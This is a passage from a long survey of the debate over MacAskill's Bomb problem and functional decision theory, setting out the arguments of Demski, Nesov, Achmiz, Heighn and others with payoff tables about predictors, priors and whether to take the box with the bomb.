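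Demski anticipated the complaint that this changes the problem, since MacAskill describes Bomb from the point of view of an agent who already sees the bomb. He answered that the description gives a failure rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. MacAskill could instead have described a case with no predictor, in which someone puts a bomb in Left for every agent who comes along and leaves a false note about a predictor. Every agent then meets the bomb, those who take Left always die, and FDT recommends Right. Demski observed that this is the same problem as Bomb for CDT and EDT, but a radically different one for FDT.

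MacAskill's supporters can use that observation to support their own side. In both versions the agent looks at the same boxes and knows the same facts about what will happen if it takes Left. They see no reason why the history of the boxes should make burning to death acceptable in only one version.

Demski's principle has two requirements. The first, to state the procedure that produces a decision problem, is much easier to accept. Bar-Hillel, Falk and Shafer had already asked for the procedure behind a probability puzzle, though only so that people could update correctly. The second, to score agents over the whole construction, needs a separate argument.

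The word "predictably" also raises a problem, because nobody can predictably put an agent who would take Left in front of the bomb. The predictor has to make a mistake first. On a strict reading, Bomb is therefore not a proper decision problem for that agent. Demski avoided this result by treating the scenario as the whole procedure, of which seeing the bomb is one rare part. With a perfect predictor, the procedure would never produce that part for such an agent. Demski thought this could count in the agent's favour, as Soares had argued in 2017. He admitted that he had made the point about constructions hastily, and suspected that much of his disagreement with MacAskill was about that point.

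### Weighting the bomb by its stated chance

Demski concluded that if a situation occurs once in a trillion trillion times according to the problem's description, an agent should give it only that much weight when choosing a strategy. Let D be the dollar amount the agent would consider equivalent to burning to death. An agent who always takes Left meets the bomb with probability 1/10²⁴, so the policy costs D/10²⁴ on average. An agent who always takes Right pays $100 every time. Left is the better policy when D/10²⁴ is less than 100, or D is less than 10²⁶. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent sees a bomb too.

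$10²⁶ is roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output, so Left is the better policy for almost any finite value of a life. The prior favours Right for an agent that would accept no chance of such a death for any sum, since that agent has no finite D, but the same agent would also have to refuse to cross a quiet road to collect $100.

One commenter objected to the extreme numbers on both sides of this calculation. He described a button that pays $100 but has a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of burning to death whoever presses it. He thought most people would not touch it, and that Bomb makes FDT look bad by exploiting the same bias. He proposed replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and perhaps making the predictor less reliable. With a failure rate of 1%, always taking Left costs an average of $10.

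| | Death valued at $10 million, failure rate 1 in 10²⁴ | $1,000 fine, failure rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of always taking Left | $10⁻¹⁷ | $10 |
| Average cost of always taking Right | $100 | $100 |
| Highest penalty at which Left is no worse on average | $10²⁶ | $10,000 |
| Extra cost of Left once the penalty is in view | $9,999,900 | $900 |

Suppose 10,000 agents of each kind play the version with the fine. Among those who always take Left, 9,900 pay nothing and 100 pay $1,000 each, for a total of $100,000. Those who always take Right pay $100 each, for a total of $1,000,000. But among only the agents who found a fine in Left, those who took Left lost $1,000 each and those who took Right lost $100 each. The two sides disagree about this game in the same way they disagree about Bomb.

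There is some evidence that people handle such numbers badly. In *High Stakes Decision Making*, Luce, Lippman and colleagues reviewed research on high-stakes, low-probability choices and reported that untrained people are prone to a wide range of harmful biases. They attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of precise probabilities, whereas Bomb supplies one.

The bias could affect someone who judges Demski's policy from the start, because she has to weigh a terrible death against a chance too small to imagine. It is less of a problem for MacAskill's reasoning, which involves no small probability, since an agent who sees the bomb and still takes Left is certain to burn. The fine makes FDT's recommendation less shocking, because a reader may accept an unnecessary loss of $900 more easily than an agonizing death. But Guaranteed Payoffs forbids both, so the smaller stakes don't weaken MacAskill's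 argument.

### The gambler and the air passenger

Demski compared MacAskill's objection to criticizing a gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who would take Left does better than an agent who would take Right. If the first agent meets the bomb anyway, it is like a gambler who loses a bet at those odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. Vaniver made a similar comparison to people who board a plane that then crashes. Nobody should call them fools for choosing that plane, because they had to choose without knowing it would crash.

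Both comparisons are good defences of a policy chosen in advance, but they fit the moment of choice in Bomb less well. The gambler has already placed his bet and the passengers are already on board, but the agent looking at the bomb hasn't yet taken either box. A closer comparison would be a passenger who sees at the gate that the engine is on fire and boards because planes rarely crash. Vaniver's coin bet is a better model than his plane, because the agent in the bet learns that it has lost and still has to decide whether to pay.

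Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, sided with Demski. In a draft entry he posted beneath MacAskill's essay, he agreed that a decision should be judged by the probability distribution that defines the problem. He wrote that FDT does badly only if one makes a new problem by conditioning on a highly improbable event. This describes the disagreement accurately, though MacAskill would reply that the agent has to condition on the bomb because the bomb is there.

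Vaniver was more guarded than Shah. He accepted that an agent needs some justification for going from considering the consequences of its present act to caring about all its possible selves, and he found the existing case less compelling than he would have liked. He also wrote that an FDT agent should expect to do well from the "natural" starting point, but not from every starting point. In Bomb, the natural starting point is presumably just before the simulation, but neither Vaniver nor Demski gave a general rule for finding it.

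### Savage's framework and game trees

Demski claimed that the case for Left doesn't depend on strange reasoning about what would follow if a function had a different output. He appealed to the standard framework that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. In it, a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability, and treats every option as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Demski said there are only two ways to put Bomb into this form. The first includes only the certain choice between a bomb and a $100 charge, and leaves out the predictor. The second uses the prior, and Savage's framework then supports Left.

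The second way works only if the probabilities of the listed states do not depend on which option the agent takes, as Savage's method requires. The table gives the cost of three policies under two lists of states. As before, the simulated agent sees a bomb, so "correct" means that the predictor foresaw what the agent would do on seeing one.

| Policy | Predictor correct | Predictor wrong | She predicted Right | She predicted Left |
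|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Left | $0 | D | D | $0 |
| Always Right | $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left | $100 | $0 | $100 | $0 |

If the states are "correct" and "wrong", the failure rate gives their probabilities, and always taking Left is best for any D below about 10²⁶. If the states are "predicted Right" and "predicted Left", the third policy costs less than always taking Left in one state and the same in the other, so it is better whatever the probabilities are. A causal decision theorist will insist on the second pair of states, because the prediction has already been made when the agent chooses. Using the first pair assumes that the prediction would have been different if the policy had been different. Demski's appeal to Savage therefore supports Left for an agent that fixes its policy before the simulation runs, but the dispute over Bomb is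 about an agent that chooses afterwards.

Demski made a related claim about one-player game trees. He argued that FDT's recommendation in Bomb is the best strategy for the tree as a whole, while CDT's comes from adding Selten's requirement that a plan also be best from each later point onwards. In his view, dropping that requirement leaves the player with UDT.

Demski also used these trees to answer another of MacAskill's objections. MacAskill had called it a weak argument to say that FDT does best in "fair" problems without being able to define them. Demski agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares had "dropped the ball" and proposed replacing their claim with one about one-player trees, which can't represent unfair problems. In such a tree, the policy with the highest prior expected value is well defined, and UDT follows it by definition. He acknowledged that the trees do not cover games with several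 players or uncertainty about mathematics. They also don't settle whether to drop Selten's requirement.

### Avocado or hummus

MacAskill had already seen part of Demski's answer in Demski's comments on the draft, which said that FDT aims to maximize expected utility according to the prior of the problem in question. MacAskill thought it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never state this standard, and he added a counterexample to his essay. Someone is choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. Her prior was that she prefers avocado, but she has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argued that avocado has the higher expected utility according to her prior, but that she should obviously choose hummus.

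Demski replied that the prior is for judging policies, and a policy may depend on what the agent has learned. Suppose the agent's prior gives a 70% chance that she prefers an avocado sandwich to a hummus one. The sandwich she prefers is worth $10 to her, and the other is worth $6. By the prior, always choosing avocado has an expected value of $8.80, always choosing hummus $7.20, and choosing whichever she learns she prefers $10. Under the best policy by the prior, she therefore eats hummus once she learns she prefers it, just as she would by updating.

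This answers the example completely. MacAskill had used the prior to score a single act, which UDT does not do. But his reading of Yudkowsky and Soares was understandable, since they mostly compare acts and say only in a footnote that they would prefer agents to choose whole policies. Demski attributed the missing standard to their focus on the hardest cases, where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear what "expected utility by the prior" means.

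The conflict returns if the café gives $5 in advance to every customer it expects to order avocado even if she turns out to prefer hummus, and its predictions are always right. Always ordering avocado is then worth $13.80 by the prior, compared with $10 for ordering whichever she prefers. A UDT agent who prefers hummus will take the $5 and order avocado, although hummus would give her $4 more at that point. The original sandwich example had no such conflict because nobody was rewarding her for what she would do in a situation she might never reach.

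### Payoffs in worlds the agent is not in

MacAskill also objected more generally to judging by the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that an FDT agent will sometimes accept low utility in the world it observes because of what happens in worlds where it would have observed something else. MacAskill did not find it compelling to assess an agent by how well it does in worlds it isn't in. He added that CDT and EDT could also do well by this test, depending on which worlds one is allowed to pick.

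The construction principle answers the second of these points well, because the procedure that fills the boxes, rather than anyone's choice, determines which worlds count and how much. It doesn't answer the first point. The procedure establishes how often Left would have been empty, but MacAskill denies that this frequency matters to an agent who knows Left isn't empty. Critics have made the same claim since 2021.

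Demski did argue against treating the three theories as equals, each best by its own standard. If CDT and EDT agents could choose which theory to use in later problems, they would often choose FDT by their own standards, whereas an FDT agent would choose FDT again. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise argue that a correct theory should endorse its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, disagree and hold that it can be rational to plan one thing and later do another.

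MacAskill also disputed Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that any parent would be glad to hear that their daughter follows FDT. He replied that this depends on what the parent knows. If the predictors are long dead and he can't see into the opaque boxes in her Newcomb problem, he would hope that she follows EDT or FDT. If he can see into them and she can't, he would hope that she follows CDT and takes every box. By the same reasoning, a parent who could see the bomb would hope that she takes Right. A commenter said that he would want his child to follow FDT even if he knew what was in the boxes, so the same disagreement seems to arise among parents.

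### Good dispositions and irrational acts

MacAskill did not deny that an agent can benefit from being the sort FDT describes, but he thought that Yudkowsky and Soares had mixed up several questions. To separate them, he used a distinction from moral philosophy between a standard for what counts as success and a procedure for achieving it. In chess, for example, checkmate determines who has won, but players try to win by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. MacAskill understood CDT and EDT as standards for acts. He thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure would serve an agent best over its life, in which case FDT is not a rival to CDT or EDT.

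He proposed to keep both questions within one theory. Under what he called global expected utility theory, the right thing of any kind, whether an act, a character, a rule or a way of making decisions, is the one that maximizes expected utility. He modeled it on global consequentialism in ethics, which Ord's *How to be a consequentialist about everything* describes as the view that we should assess acts, rules, motives and everything else by their consequences. MacAskill preferred the causal version. In Bomb, it implies that the right disposition before the simulation was to take Left, but that the right act, with the bomb in view, is to take Right.

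Parfit (2001) defended this kind of separation long before FDT existed. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* responds to David Gauthier, who held that acting on a disposition is rational if having the disposition is best for us. Parfit imagined two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. It might be better for the second person to be someone who really does ignore threats. Parfit argued that this would not make it rational to act on the disposition, and if a threat came anyway, ignoring it could kill them both.

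*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a 2026 post that takes MacAskill's side, gives an example without the rarity on which Demski's reply depends. A predictor has put everyone in the world to sleep. She simulates each person and wakes only those she expects to cut off one of their own legs, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth $1,000,000 to someone and keeping the leg is worth $500,000, then by the prior, being willing to cut it off is worth $499,500 and being unwilling is worth $1,000. An FDT agent should therefore cut off its leg, even though it has been awake for thirty years and nothing it does can send it back to sleep.

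Nearly everyone who would cut off a leg wakes up and has to do it, so a defender of FDT can't say that the bad situation almost never occurs. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay, and whose only reason is that payers get rescued, has to accept the amputation too or explain the difference. MacAskill's grounds for refusing the amputation are also grounds for refusing to pay, unless the hitchhiker has some further reason to keep his word.

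The 2026 post defends the refusal on the grounds that decision theories are about which acts are rational, not which dispositions are useful or how to program an AI. One LessWrong commenter called this "tendentious" and objected to settling the argument by definition. Yudkowsky and Soares connect rational acts to useful dispositions by arguing that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without the expense and foresight that binding requires. Causal decision theorists can reply, as they do in Newcomb's problem, that only the earlier commitment does any good.

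Demski replied that distinguishing carefully between acts, policies and procedures does not separate them in the way MacAskill needs. He thought that the best procedures should follow the best policies, and that those policies should recommend the best acts. He also pointed out that MacAskill's global theory applies to the output of an algorithm on a particular input as well. For the input "there is a bomb in Left", the best output is Left even by causal standards, because changing what the algorithm returns also changes what the predictor's simulation returns. Under the theory, then, the best output is Left and the best act is taking Right, but an agent who chooses a box by running the algorithm can't do both.

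Moral philosophers have faced a similar problem, in which the best motive a person could have would lead her to act in a way that isn't best. Greaves (2020), in *Global consequentialism*, calls this the inconsistency objection and defends the global view against it. MacAskill's own answer was that taking Left is irrational but results from a disposition that it was rational to have, so no single thing is both rational and irrational. The two verdicts are consistent, and the agent in front of the boxes knows what to do if, as MacAskill assumes, it should follow the verdict on the act.

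## What the Bomb description leaves unstated, 2019 to 2026

Demski's claim that Left is the best output for the input "there is a bomb in Left" assumes that the predictor gave the simulated agent that input. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes her only as "running a simulation of you and seeing what that simulation did". She ran it before deciding whether to plant a bomb, so she could not copy the boxes' actual contents. She could have shown the simulated agent a bomb in Left, an empty Left box or two closed boxes. Readers noticed this gap in 2019, soon after MacAskill published the problem, and the best policy depends on what the simulated agent saw.

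### What the simulated agent sees

An agent facing Bomb finds either a bomb in Left or nothing, and it can take Left or Right in each case, so it has four possible policies. In the table, e is the chance that the predictor is wrong about what the agent would do in the situation she simulated, and D is again the dollar equivalent of burning to death. The figures in parentheses are for the milder version of the game, which has a 1% failure rate and a $1,000 fine in place of the bomb.

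| Policy | Average cost if the simulation sees a bomb | Average cost if the simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Always Left | eD ($10) | eD ($10) |
| Left if there is a bomb, otherwise Right | eD + 100(1 − e) ($109) | D(1 − e) + 100e ($991) |
| Right if there is a bomb, otherwise Left | 100(1 − e) ($99) | 100e ($1) |
| Always Right | 100 ($100) | 100 ($100) |

If the simulation sees a bomb, Demski's argument works, and always taking Left is the cheapest policy for almost any D.

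If the simulated agent sees an empty box, the prediction depends on what the agent does when Left is empty. An agent who takes an empty Left box will almost always get one. If the predictor errs and plants a bomb, the agent can pay $100 to avoid it, and its willingness to pay does not make the bomb any more likely. Taking Right only on seeing a bomb therefore costs 100e on average, or $10⁻²² at MacAskill's failure rate. This is the best policy, and all four theories recommend it, including taking Right when the bomb is in view. They also agree if the simulated agent sees closed boxes, because the prediction again does not depend on how the agent responds to seeing a bomb.

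MacAskill's explanation of why FDT recommends Left holds only if the simulated agent faced the same situation as the real one. Heighn's *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021), a LessWrong post replying to MacAskill, accepts that FDT recommends Left and argues that Left is correct. When a commenter asked whether the simulation included the predictor's note, Heighn answered that the choice and the prediction would be linked either way. The commenter replied that owning the same type of calculator means nothing "if you're pressing different buttons". The commenter was right, at least by Yudkowsky and Soares's own comparison, in which two calculators must agree only when they work out the same sum.

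Judged by the prior, an agent unsure what the simulation saw should usually take Left, even though Right may seem safer. Let p be the chance that the simulation saw an empty box. In the version with the fine, always taking Left costs $10 whatever p is, while taking Right only on seeing a fine costs 99 − 98p dollars. Always taking Left is therefore better unless p is above about 91%. With MacAskill's failure rate and a life valued at $10 million, Right is the better response to a bomb only if p is within about one part in 10¹⁹ of certainty.

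### Whether the agent might be the simulation

If the simulated agent sees exactly what the real one sees, an agent looking at a bomb may be unable to tell whether it is the real agent or the simulated one. Heighn later argued, in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, that MacAskill was therefore wrong to say that the FDT agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that it will burn. If the agent is simulated, taking Left burns nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty.

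As in the absent-minded driver problem, how likely the agent is to be in the simulation or in reality depends on its policy. We can estimate this by counting how often the agent sees a bomb in each. An agent who would take Left sees a simulated bomb in every game but a real one only once in a trillion trillion games, so when it sees a bomb, it is almost certainly in the simulation. An agent who would take Right sees a bomb once in the simulation and nearly always again in reality, so it has about an even chance of being in either.

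Suppose that the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one and reasons causally, treating what it does in the other position as fixed. An agent who always takes Left then has no reason to switch, because it is probably the simulation, and if it took Right, the predictor would plant a bomb that its real counterpart would take. But an agent who takes Right on seeing a bomb also has no reason to switch if D is above about $200. Taking Left would have an even chance of saving its counterpart $100 and an even chance of setting itself on fire. So even a CDT agent could settle on Left in this version, though it could equally settle on Right. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would take Right, because its choice could affect it only if it were real.

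MacAskill can avoid these complications by having the predictor analyse the agent's brain instead of running a simulation, as a commenter on *Critiques of FDT* suggested. The agent would then have little reason to suspect that it was a simulation, so MacAskill could still stipulate that it is certain to burn if it takes Left. FDT would still recommend Left as long as the analysis amounted to working out what the agent's decision function returns on seeing a bomb.

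### The note and the open boxes

MacAskill mentions one note but doesn't specify whether the predictor always leaves one, whether her notes are always honest, or whether the simulation saw one. Since the boxes are open, an honest note adds nothing to what the agent can learn from the bomb, but it can still change which policy is best. Suppose the simulation saw a bomb but no note, and the predictor wrote the note afterwards. The agent can then plan to take Left if it sees a bomb without a note, and Right if it sees a bomb with one. The predictor will predict Left and leave that box empty. If she mistakenly puts a bomb there, the agent will see the note and pay $100 instead of burning.

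An agent can exploit any difference between the simulation and reality. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) makes the same point about Newcomb's problem, where an agent that could tell it was in the simulation would take one box there and both boxes in reality. The case for Left in Bomb therefore requires that the simulation include the note as well as the bomb, and that it give the agent no clue that it is a simulation.

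But the predictor then has to show the simulated agent a note about a prediction she has not yet made. *Pragmatic FDT* argues that she can leave an informative note only if she knows what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise. Foreseeing what will actually happen is not enough. For example, an agent might read the note and do the opposite, taking Left if she writes "I predicted Right" and Right if she writes "I predicted Left". No predictor can give this agent an honest note and also be right about its choice.

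A commenter on *Critiques of FDT* worked out what this implies for the failure rate. Let n be the chance that the predictor leaves a note and t the chance that a note is honest. Against the contrary agent, every honest note makes her prediction wrong, so she errs at least nt of the time. To keep her failure rate at one in a trillion trillion, nt can be no higher. If all her notes are honest, she can leave a note in at most about one game in a trillion trillion. If she leaves a note in every game, nearly all must be lies.

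An open box reveals the prediction as well as a note does, so leaving fewer notes isn't enough to solve this. An agent who takes Left if it sees a bomb there and Right if it doesn't will contradict the predictor without any note. A commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* called such an agent SpiteBot and pointed out that a predictor who shows it the boxes can never be right about it. Another commenter suggested that the predictor might be reliable about every agent but seldom leave the boxes open or write a note. SpiteBot could then still face MacAskill's scenario, but only very rarely.

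A simpler repair is to change what counts as a failure. Suppose the predictor forecasts only what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, as in the middle column of the table. She predicts that SpiteBot would take Left, so she leaves Left empty, and SpiteBot takes Right. Her forecast was still correct, because SpiteBot would have taken Left if there had been a bomb. She can now have the same failure rate with every agent, whether or not the boxes are open. Another commenter on Heighn's defence proposed almost the same repair in 2021, but in that version the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she left her note. The commenter added that without this assumption FDT would recommend Right.

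The repair also settles what the predictor does when either prediction would come true. An agent who takes Right if there is a bomb and Left otherwise will confirm whichever prediction the predictor makes. If she is free to choose, she can make the agent pay $100 every time or never, without ever being wrong. A commenter whom others in the discussion call Nate, apparently Nate Soares, noted that her choice affects whether taking Left is worthwhile. Being willing to take Left on seeing a bomb helps the agent only if the predictor is "trigger-happy" and plants a bomb whenever she can do so without being wrong, rather than only for agents who would take Right even when Left is empty.

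### What the failure rate measures

MacAskill also does not specify which agents the predictor's failure rate covers. A commenter on Heighn's defence listed three possible meanings: an estimate from an immense number of past predictions, a theoretical average over some assumed mix of agents, or an upper limit for every agent in every situation. The commenter ruled out the upper limit because some agents would defy any prediction they could see. An estimate or an average may tell an agent very little if that agent is unlike those on which the figure is based. The commenter concluded that FDT recommends Right in the problem as MacAskill wrote it.

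ObeyBot, an agent that always makes the prediction come true, shows how misleading a predictor's track record can be. Suppose the predictor has met only ObeyBots and makes each prediction by tossing a coin. She plants a bomb when she predicts Right and leaves the box empty when she predicts Left. ObeyBot does what she predicted each time, so she has never been wrong. But an agent who always takes Left will find a bomb in half its games with her, at an average cost of D/2. In the version with the fine, that is $500, compared with $50 for an agent who takes Right only on seeing the fine.

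The commenter who invented ObeyBot imagined it as indifferent to money and death. But a CDT or EDT agent behaves the same way in Bomb, taking Right if there is a bomb and Left if there isn't. A predictor who had met only such agents would have a perfect record however she made her predictions. Even a record that is perfect both given the choice and given the prediction, in Levi's terms, can be no evidence of how accurately she would predict an agent who acts differently.

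Said Achmiz, who argued for Right throughout the discussion, read the failure rate as a record of one error in a trillion trillion predictions, and thought the agent could now add a second error to that record. He thought that someone looking at a bomb should doubt what they have heard about a long-dead predictor before they doubt what they see. This is sound reasoning about evidence, but it doesn't necessarily change which policy is best when judged by the prior probabilities.

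Suppose an agent values its life at $10 million and initially thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the predictor tosses a coin. Otherwise, it accepts the stated failure rate. By this prior, always taking Left costs about $5 on average, while taking Right on seeing a bomb costs about $100. If the agent adopts the policy of always taking Left and then sees a bomb, the odds that the predictor was tossing a coin rise to about 5 × 10¹⁷ to one. The agent then has overwhelming evidence that the failure rate does not apply to it, but its policy still requires it to take Left. By the prior, taking Right on seeing a bomb costs less on average only if the initial chance of a coin-tossing predictor is above about one in 50,000.

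A small doubt about the stated failure rate can affect the recommendation far more than a large doubt about what the simulated agent saw. A defender of Left has to assume that the rate is a known property of the predictor and that it holds for agents who would take Left.

### Three games and a disputed bomb

Nate's main argument was that the agent can reject part of MacAskill's description. In his comment, he denied seeing a bomb and wrote that MacAskill's supporters see one and lose $100, while he loses nothing.

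He prepared for this argument with an example in which a player must choose low, middle or high without knowing which of three equally likely games she is in.

| Choice | Lowball | Highball | Extremeball | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $5 | $0 | $5 | $3.33 |
| Middle | $4 | $4 | $4 | $4.00 |
| High | $0 | $5 | $5 | $3.33 |

Middle is not the best choice in any single game, and it is the worst in extremeball. But it has the highest average, so it would be unfair to call the player a fool because the game turned out to be extremeball.

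Nate divided Bomb into two games in the same way. In one, the predictor is stumped and guesses at random, which has a probability of two in a trillion trillion. Everyone agrees that an agent who sees a bomb in that game should avoid it. In the other, she predicts accurately, and an agent who takes Left on seeing a bomb makes the description false, because an accurate predictor would not have put a bomb there. Nate held that the agent is playing both games at once and should weight the stumped predictor's game by its tiny probability. A stumped predictor guesses wrong half the time, so always taking Left loses eD on average, which matches the table.

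Achmiz objected that the agent in Bomb does not have to choose one action for a mixture of games, because it can see which game it is in. This is a good objection to Nate's example. If his player could see which game she was in, she would choose low in lowball, high in highball and either in extremeball, and earn $5 every time. Similarly, an agent with a policy of always taking Left can infer that the predictor was stumped once it sees the bomb. The example shows that an agent can reasonably choose something that turns out badly when it cannot tell which game it is in, but not that it should ignore which game it is in once it knows.

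The three games also lack the feature that makes Left attractive in Bomb, because the player's policy has no effect on which game she gets or what she sees. Suppose someone offers to show the player which game she is in, but charges her $2 if he expects her to use the information. If his predictions are accurate, a player who uses the information earns $3 on average, while one who always chooses middle earns $4. Yet a player who sees that she is in lowball would still gain $1 by choosing low. This version is closer to Bomb, and it brings back the original disagreement, now about whether she should choose low.

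Nate also argued that MacAskill's description is incomplete because it doesn't specify what happens to an agent who would take Left on seeing a bomb and Right otherwise. Achmiz answered that the problem "absolutely is complete", since the question is what to do on seeing the bomb, and other situations are irrelevant because the agent isn't in them. He agreed that the agent Nate described seems to create a paradox, but considered that the predictor's problem. Whether the description is complete depends on how one judges the choice. Evaluation after observation requires only the contents of the boxes and the $100 charge, while comparing policies by the prior also requires knowing what each policy leads to when there is no bomb.

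Nate's claim that the description is partly false is harder to defend. MacAskill's predictor sometimes errs, so the description is consistent if this case is one of her errors. Nate accepted that the problem would be well formed if it stated outright that the predictor was malfunctioning and the agent saw a bomb, and said he would then take Right.

### Versions that keep the disagreement

Several ways of filling in the missing details of Bomb therefore remove the dispute. Everyone takes Right if the simulation saw an empty box, if the agent has a clue that the simulation lacked, or if the description states that the predictor has malfunctioned. The two sides still disagree if the predictor's forecast concerns what the agent does on seeing exactly what it now sees, and if her failure rate applies to agents who would take Left.

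*Pragmatic FDT* gives a version in which the predictor has a practical reason to make that forecast. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it suffers a large loss, but the extortionist also loses through wasted effort, bad publicity and police attention. The extortionist therefore predicts how the company would respond and attacks only if it expects the company to pay. What the company does when it isn't attacked makes no difference. A policy of refusing prevents nearly every attack, but a company that is attacked anyway can still recover its data for $100.

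A July 2026 restatement of Bomb makes the necessary changes by specifying that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and that the failure rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to that situation. It has no note and doesn't mention a simulation. Instead of costing $100, taking Right sets off a glitter bomb that takes the agent several hours to clean up. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, also from 2026, reprints MacAskill's original wording with all its gaps, but its objection to FDT applies equally to the restated version, because the agent can still see the bomb and FDT still recommends taking Left.

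## The objection that the situation is already given, 2021 to 2026

Repairing MacAskill's description doesn't remove the simplest objection to taking Left, which is that the bomb is already there. Said Achmiz pressed this objection in a long debate under *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn's 2021 reply to MacAskill. Achmiz had no quarrel with small risks. If the boxes stayed closed until after the choice, he wrote, Left would be a reasonable gamble, with better odds than people accept whenever they cross the street on the way to a shop. In Bomb, however, the agent can see what is in Left and can still take Right. His argument has four premises:

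1. The problem asks what the agent should do once it sees the bomb.
2. By then, the outcomes in which Left is empty have failed to occur, and nothing the agent does can bring them about.
3. An outcome that has failed to occur, and that the agent cannot bring about, gives it no reason to prefer one act to another, however probable that outcome used to be.
4. Of the outcomes that remain, losing $100 is better than burning to death.

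So the agent should take Right. The argument does not use the failure rate, because that rate only describes how likely the agent was to end up in this position. MacAskill reached the same conclusion from Guaranteed Payoffs, but premise 3 gives a reason for it.

Premise 3 also rules out some reasons for paying in other problems. In counterfactual mugging, it rules out paying Omega for the sake of the $10,000 that heads would have brought. In Parfit's hitchhiker, it rules out paying the driver merely because people who would pay get rescued. Achmiz thought the hitchhiker's case differed from Bomb because the hitchhiker has received his life and the driver wants money worth much less in return, while the agent in Bomb has received nothing. Premise 3 allows that reason for paying, since the rescue did occur.

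Another commenter tested Achmiz's position with two versions of a loan. In both, Bob will lend someone $1,000 in return for $1,100 a year later, but he has no legal way to collect. In the first version, the borrower carries an implant that will kill him if he doesn't repay. In the second, Bob's psychologists can reliably tell what the borrower would do, and Bob lends only to someone who would repay even in the very unlikely event that he needed the same $1,100 to save his life. Achmiz didn't object to the implant, but he denied that being the second kind of borrower could benefit someone, even while negotiating the loan. His reason was that "pay up or die" differs from "pay up and die". The commenter accepted the distinction but pointed out that both borrowers get the money, repay it, and die in the unlikely event that they need the $1,100 to survive.

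Achmiz's view of the loan is hard to defend, and his argument doesn't depend on it. Premise 3 concerns the reasons someone has after learning the facts, so Achmiz could have agreed with MacAskill and Parfit that it is sometimes beneficial to acquire a disposition that later leads to irrational acts.

### Nesov's reply

Vladimir Nesov, who had devised counterfactual mugging, answered that premise 3 is false for an agent that follows UDT. He described the problem as a sample space, the set of all the ways things could turn out. Seeing the bomb places the agent in one region of that space, and its act selects a smaller region within it. A UDT agent aims to maximize expected utility over the entire space, so outcomes outside the agent's region still count, even if that region is called "actual". Achmiz replied that this goal is moot once the bomb has appeared, because one region has occurred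 and the others haven't. Nesov said that the goal might be moot for other ways of making decisions, but that it is a UDT agent's only goal.

By "moot", Achmiz may have meant that the agent can no longer do anything for its goal. Nesov has an answer to that. Under the prior probabilities, the policy of taking Left on seeing the bomb costs almost nothing, while the policy of taking Right costs about $100, and an agent has the first policy only if it would take Left when the bomb appears. So an agent that takes Left makes no mistake by its own standard. But if Achmiz meant that the goal is no longer worth having, Nesov only told him that UDT agents have it, which gives someone who cares about how her life goes from here on no reason to adopt it.

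Nesov added that this goal makes UDT reflectively stable, meaning that an agent that reasons this way has no wish to start reasoning differently. An agent that updates is not stable, since it would often give something up in advance to bind its later self. Stability is an advantage for anyone designing an agent, but it doesn't answer Achmiz's question of why the later self should go along with the plan. Nesov showed that one can consistently reject premise 3, but he mostly restated the difference when it came to whether anyone should.

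Nesov also questioned premise 1. He said that people who discuss UDT don't make the natural assumption that the situation in a thought experiment is really happening, because the agent's policy affects which situations happen. It makes sense to ask how somebody would react if the sky turned green, even though it never will, and a predictor can work out the answer. For an agent who would take Left, the scene with the bomb nearly always exists only in the predictor's calculations.

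Achmiz found this incoherent, since anything that is happening to him is real. Nesov answered that an agent can't conclude that a scene is real from seeing it happen, because the agent reasons the same way when a predictor evaluates its response. This explains how a question about a scene that never occurs can have an answer. The argument works better for transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, which Nesov considered a much cleaner example, than for Bomb. The predictor in Bomb sometimes fails, so the scene can be real, and Achmiz can add to premise 1 that the scene is real.

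### Which facts to hold fixed

Achmiz relied on the intuition that an agent should take the bomb for granted. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow (2022) offers causal decision theorists a more careful account of what to take for granted. His cases involve an oracle who can see the future and reports it accurately, and he doesn't discuss Bomb.

In one case, a woman can pay $50 for a bet that pays out $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so she would gain $100 or lose $50. Based on the coin's chances alone, her expected gain is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25. Before she decides, the oracle tells her that the coin will land tails. Gallow says she should refuse the bet, even though he thinks the objective chance of heads is still 50%.

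Gallow writes the value of an act A as V(A) = Σ C(w) · D_A(w), where C(w) is the agent's present probability for a possible world w, and D_A(w) measures how good the result would be if she did A in that world. If she works out D from the coin's chances, betting is worth $25 in every world, whatever the oracle tells her. Gallow instead requires her to hold fixed every fact that her act does not causally influence. Her bet doesn't influence the coin, so betting is worth $100 in worlds where it lands heads and −$50 in worlds where it lands tails. She is certain that it lands tails, so the bet is worth −$50 to her.

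Under his rule, the agent should also take Right in Bomb. Taking a box does not causally affect whether Left contains a bomb, so the agent should hold the bomb fixed, and the predictor's failure rate matters no more than the coin's 50%.

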